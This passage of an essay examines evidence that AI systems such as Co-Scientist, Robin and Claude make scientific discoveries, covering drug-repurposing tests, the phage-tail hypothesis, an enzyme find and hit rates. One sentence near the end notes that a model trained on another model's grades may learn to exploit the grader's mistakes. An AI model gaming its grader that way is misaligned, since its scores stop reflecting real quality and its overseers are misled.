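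Experiments also give less certain answers. Suppose one in fifty of a model's hypotheses is true, and an experiment confirms 80% of the true ones but also 5% of the false ones. Out of 1,000 hypotheses, it will confirm 16 true ones and 49 false ones, so only about a quarter of the positive results are right. Repeating the experiment on those 65 raises the share that are right to 84%, if the errors are independent.

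The published findings that a model combines are also less reliable than theorems. Anything that follows from two theorems is true, but if two independent biological findings each have a 70% chance of holding up, there is only about a 50% chance that both will. Failed experiments also often go unpublished, so a model may propose an idea that somebody has already tried without success.

### Google's Co-Scientist

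The best-documented attempt is Co-Scientist, a group of agents built on Google's Gemini 2.0 (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025, *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*). A scientist enters a research goal. One agent searches the literature and drafts hypotheses, and another reviews them for errors and novelty. A third compares them in pairs by simulating a debate between scientists, and gives each hypothesis an Elo rating, like a chess player's. A fourth combines and rewrites the best ones, and the new versions go back to the third agent for comparison.

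This resembles Gwern's daydreaming proposal, except that a person sets the goal, and it shares the weakness that a model judges the ideas. Across 203 research goals, Co-Scientist's ratings of its own ideas rose as it used more computing time, but the later ideas may not have been better. In a small test on 11 problems, experts ranked the answers of four AI systems from 1 (best) to 4. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, but random ranking would give each system an average of 2.5.

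#### Leukaemia and liver disease

Laboratory tests are better evidence. Gottweis and colleagues had Co-Scientist look for new uses of 2,300 approved drugs in 34 types of cancer. They then focused on acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer, and oncologists chose five of the thirty highest-ranked candidates. Three of these (binimetinib, pacritinib and cerivastatin) inhibited leukaemia cells in a dish, and the other two had little or no effect.

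Some evidence already supported the three successes. Binimetinib had even been tested in a clinical trial in leukaemia, where it did little for patients who had already had many treatments. Co-Scientist suggested giving it to newly diagnosed patients instead, an idea that an experiment on cells can't test. In a later analysis, the system recommended the drug for frail, heavily treated patients, a group much like the one in the trial. Cerivastatin is also an unpromising candidate, because its maker withdrew it in 2001 for causing severe muscle damage.

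The researchers then asked for drugs that nobody had tested against this leukaemia, even in the laboratory. Experts picked three from the list, and one, KIRA6, worked. It blocks IRE1α, a protein that helps cells cope with badly folded proteins. Other scientists had already studied IRE1α in leukaemia, so the inference has the same form as Swanson's about fish oil. KIRA6 acts on IRE1α, and IRE1α matters in leukaemia, so KIRA6 might treat leukaemia.

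| Cells | Dose of KIRA6 for half the maximum effect (nanomolar) |
|---|---|
| KG-1a (leukaemia) | 10 |
| NOMO-1 (leukaemia) | 144 |
| TK6 (not leukaemia) | 180 |
| HL-60 (leukaemia) | 870 |
| MOLM-13 (leukaemia) | 1,750 |

Gottweis and colleagues emphasise that KG-1a cells were 18 times as sensitive to KIRA6 as the TK6 control cells. But two of the four leukaemia lines were less sensitive than the controls, so a dose high enough to kill those cancers would harm other cells first. The result doesn't confirm the reasoning about IRE1α either, because KIRA6 also strongly inhibits KIT, a protein involved in some leukaemias.

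Co-Scientist also proposed seven drug combinations, which the researchers tested on two leukaemia cell lines. Two combinations were synergistic in both lines, meaning that the drugs had a larger combined effect than expected from their separate effects. One wasn't synergistic in either line, and the other four gave different results in the two lines.

Experts selected three of the system's proposed targets for treating liver fibrosis, a build-up of scar tissue. All three are proteins that control which genes are active. Drugs against two of them reduced scarring in miniature livers grown from human cells. One of these drugs, vorinostat, is already approved to treat cancer, and Gottweis and colleagues present this as an unexpected connection between cancer and liver disease. But Steven O'Reilly of the biotechnology company Alcyomics told New Scientist in 2025 that the drugs were already well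 known to counter fibrosis and that the result contained nothing new.

#### Borrowed tails

In the most famous test, the answer could be checked against an existing unpublished result. The test concerned stretches of bacterial DNA called cf-PICIs, which can carry genes for antibiotic resistance. They spread with the help of phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. A phage has a shell that holds its DNA and a tail that attaches to a bacterium, and each kind of tail fits only certain species. The cf-PICIs make their own shells but no tails. José Penadés, Tiago Costa and their colleagues at Imperial College London wanted to know how the same cf-PICIs had got into very different species.

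Researchers had found that the shells of cf-PICIs pick up tails from different phages, which lets them enter different bacteria. Before publishing this, they gave Co-Scientist the question and a little background. Two days later, its top-ranked hypothesis was that cf-PICIs interact with the tails of diverse phages to reach more hosts.

New Scientist then pointed out that the same laboratory had published a paper in 2023 about how these elements take tails from phages, and that Co-Scientist had been given it. At the time, the researchers thought an element could take tails only from a phage in the same cell. They later discovered that shells without tails can leave the cell and find tails outside. The magazine suggested that the system may have succeeded because it overlooked the supposed restriction that had held people back. Penadés said that everything had already been published, "but in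 different bits", and that the system had put the bits together.

The hypothesis was correct, and the specialists had taken years to reach it. But the main clue came from their own earlier work, so this result combines knowledge within one field. The test also covered only one question, chosen by people who knew it had a good answer.

### Robin and macular degeneration

Unlike Co-Scientist, Robin, a system from the non-profit research organisation FutureHouse, also interprets the experiments. In *Robin* (2025), the system looked for a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. In a healthy eye, a layer of cells behind the retina swallows the worn-out parts of light-sensing cells. This process, called phagocytosis, tends to fail in the disease.

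Robin searched the literature and proposed helping the cells to swallow more. It suggested drugs that might do this, and people tested them on cells in the laboratory. An agent called Finch analysed the measurements, and Robin used the analysis to choose the next drugs. Ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already prescribe as eye drops for glaucoma, had the strongest effect. It is a ROCK inhibitor, which means it blocks an enzyme that helps control a cell's internal skeleton.

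Other researchers had suggested ROCK inhibitors for wet macular degeneration, in which abnormal blood vessels grow under the retina. According to *Robin*, nobody had proposed their effect on phagocytosis as a reason to use them for the dry form. If so, the system did connect separate findings, which is what Patel asked about. But the findings were closely related, because eye specialists already knew the drug and had considered its class for the wet form.

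The evidence is also at an early stage. Getting cells in a dish to engulf more material doesn't show that a drug would preserve a patient's sight. *Robin* calls ripasudil the most potent of the compounds tested, but one compound will usually rank highest in any test, so this doesn't show how often the system's suggestions work. Finch also needed carefully written prompts from experts to produce reliable analyses, so the system is less independent than a description of its steps suggests.

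### An enzyme with CRISPR-like repeats

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had discovered a new enzyme system in a search for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA and that biologists use in many laboratory methods. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues explain in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that they used a language model because ordinary software sorts DNA sequences by features listed in advance, so it misses oddities that nobody thought to list. An expert can spot these oddities but can't read through 1.9 billion clusters of related proteins.

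About 950 Claude agents did the search in 21 hours. They identified 3,500 candidate systems and narrowed them to 20, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic says Claude discovered novel enzyme system* (2026). One of the most interesting came from jumbo phages, which have unusually large genomes. A partner gene and a row of repeated units, each about 200 DNA letters long, were next to the gene for the enzyme. Anthropic compared the repeats to CRISPR, the bacterial defence system behind modern gene editing, which biologists first noticed as an odd series of repeats.

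The comparison covers only the layout. Yoon and colleagues found that an infecting phage makes a lot of RNA from the repeats, but they haven't shown that the enzyme is active and don't know what the system does. The biologist Lucas Harrington objects that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the discovery comes when somebody works out what the cluster is for (MIT Technology Review, summarised in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor*, September 2026). That distinction hardly exists for a mathematical proof, because a proof needs no further experiment.

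#### The Copenhagen team's work

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his team had studied the same enzymes for four years and had known about the repeats for more than a year. The team hadn't published this finding but had shared unpublished information with Claude while using it to write code and draft papers. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) reports that Mestre worried Anthropic had used the information to train later models. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication on the system, that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts, and that its biology team couldn't see them.

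Hunt (2026), in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, reports that Mestre called the two findings essentially the same but did not allege deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic's documents differ on this. *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says its scientists gave "only high-level direction", but the technical report describes a second phase in which they directed the analysis while Claude wrote and ran the code. The first phase, which produced the candidates, ran without the scientists.

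The evidence favours Anthropic on the narrower question of how Claude noticed the repeats. Yoon and colleagues report that the transcripts show Claude examining the DNA itself, and link this behaviour to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. Simple recall of Mestre's work wouldn't look like that. But a model that had learned from his chats which oddities were worth pursuing might produce much the same transcripts, so they can't replace an audit of the training data.

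Even if Claude did everything that Anthropic says, its achievement was to notice something odd in a very large collection of data. Patel described a different achievement, combining two findings that separate groups of specialists had already made.

### Hit rates

Most reports of AI discovery in science give a success without the number of attempts. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*, for example, relays Anthropic's statement that laboratory tests had validated one of its model's hypotheses, about a protein in the bacterium *E. coli* that new antibiotics might target. It doesn't say how many hypotheses failed. The cases with a count are few:

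| What the system proposed | Successes | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|
| Leukaemia drugs, some with earlier evidence | 3 of 5 | Inhibited leukaemia cells |
| Leukaemia drugs without earlier evidence | 1 of 3 | Inhibited leukaemia cells |
| Leukaemia drug combinations | 2 of 7 | Synergy in both cell lines |
| Targets for liver fibrosis | 2 of 3 | Less scarring in miniature livers |
| Proteins that bind to a chosen target | 14 of 15 | At least one design bound |

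The first four rows are for Co-Scientist, and their samples are too small to support strong conclusions. One success in three is compatible with a true rate anywhere between 1% and 90%. Experts also chose which single drugs and liver targets to test, so those rates partly measure the experts' judgement. The leukaemia study didn't test a comparison group of drugs that oncologists had picked without the system, so it doesn't show whether the system helped.

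The last row comes from Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026), which reports that 22–35% of Claude's individual designs bound to their targets, compared with 10–15% in a typical project. This is the clearest evidence in the table that a model improves on usual practice. But designing a protein to fit a known target is a well-defined engineering task with a fairly quick test, and it doesn't require noticing a link between two literatures.

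The best scientific counterpart to the unit distance proof would be a prediction that linked two distant literatures and then held up in patients, and none of these cases comes close. Lecoq, a researcher who uses Anthropic's Claude Science to write literature reviews, told The Scientist that it covers far more papers than people do, but that people are better at connecting disparate concepts that may be missing from its training data. He also said it couldn't access paywalled papers, a limitation Co-Scientist shares.

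### Will mathematical ability carry over?

One explanation for this thin record is that models are good at science but laboratories are slow. Another is that training on problems with checkable answers has made models much better at such problems than at everything else. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, argues for the second explanation, describing a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks where success is easy to verify and on open-ended ones.

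In a project called CRUX, leading AI agents carried out open-ended AI research and wrote papers about it, which expert reviewers unambiguously rejected. Slow laboratories can't explain the failure, because agents can run experiments on AI systems by computer. The agents seem to have lacked something else, such as the judgement to pick a worthwhile question or to see when a result is too weak to publish.

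METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, found a similar pattern in November 2026. It measures the length of the tasks that models can complete by how long they take people. According to MIT Technology Review, as relayed in a November edition of Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), models were still improving exponentially on some tasks but did worse on new tasks that required judgement. For instance, METR asked them to design tests of AI systems, and its researchers considered none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

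Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares forecasts based on METR's benchmark with internal data from OpenAI and Google. For the longest tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the forecast length was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The forecasts were extrapolated from models' scores on other tests, which may explain some of the difference.

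These studies provide good evidence of a gap and weaker evidence that it is growing. A first round of rejected papers can't show a trend. Naam reports that OpenAI's internal figure rose much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied, but that trend covers only four months. Even if the gap is widening, models could be getting better at both kinds of task.

People who expect mathematical ability to carry over to other fields argue that much of it isn't specific to mathematics. A model that has learned to break a problem into parts, notice a contradiction and abandon a failing approach could do the same in biology. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), by Huan, Li and colleagues, examined more than 20 models and found that most of those that had improved at mathematics had gained little in other subjects. But when the researchers trained one model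 on mathematics alone, reinforcement learning produced gains that carried over well to other subjects, whereas training on worked solutions often made the model worse at them. Since developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, this gives the argument some support, although the tests in other subjects also had known answers, unlike open problems.

Theoretical physics provides an example. In February 2026, four physicists and OpenAI published a formula for certain interactions of gluons, the particles that bind quarks together, under conditions where physicists had assumed that these interactions vanish. The four physicists had worked out small cases by hand. GPT-5.2 Pro simplified their results and guessed the general formula, and another OpenAI model proved it. The models' mathematical ability carried over to physics, but people could still check the answer by calculation.

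The optimists' most striking evidence is a heavily redacted METR study from early November, which suggested that AI might be doubling the pace of AI research at Anthropic. This is hard to reconcile with the view that models are useless for open-ended work, but it is compatible with the CRUX result, because models can speed up research a great deal by writing the code and running the experiments while people choose the questions and judge the results.

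The two sides therefore disagree most about who can supply the judgement. Developers could train models on open-ended tasks by having experts or other models grade the results. Expert grading is slow and expensive, and a model trained on another model's grades may learn to exploit the grader's mistakes, the danger that Gwern saw in daydreaming. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their evaluations as models improve, which will show whether the rejections continue.

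Even if a model had excellent judgement, researchers would still have to wait for clinical trials. Kapoor and colleagues accept this, but ask whether computer simulations and regulatory changes could speed up drug testing. Researchers could measure the quality of models' hypotheses sooner by repeating Penadés's test on a larger scale. A hundred laboratories could each give the models a question that they had answered but never published or discussed with a chatbot. The share of correct guesses would give a hit rate without new experiments.
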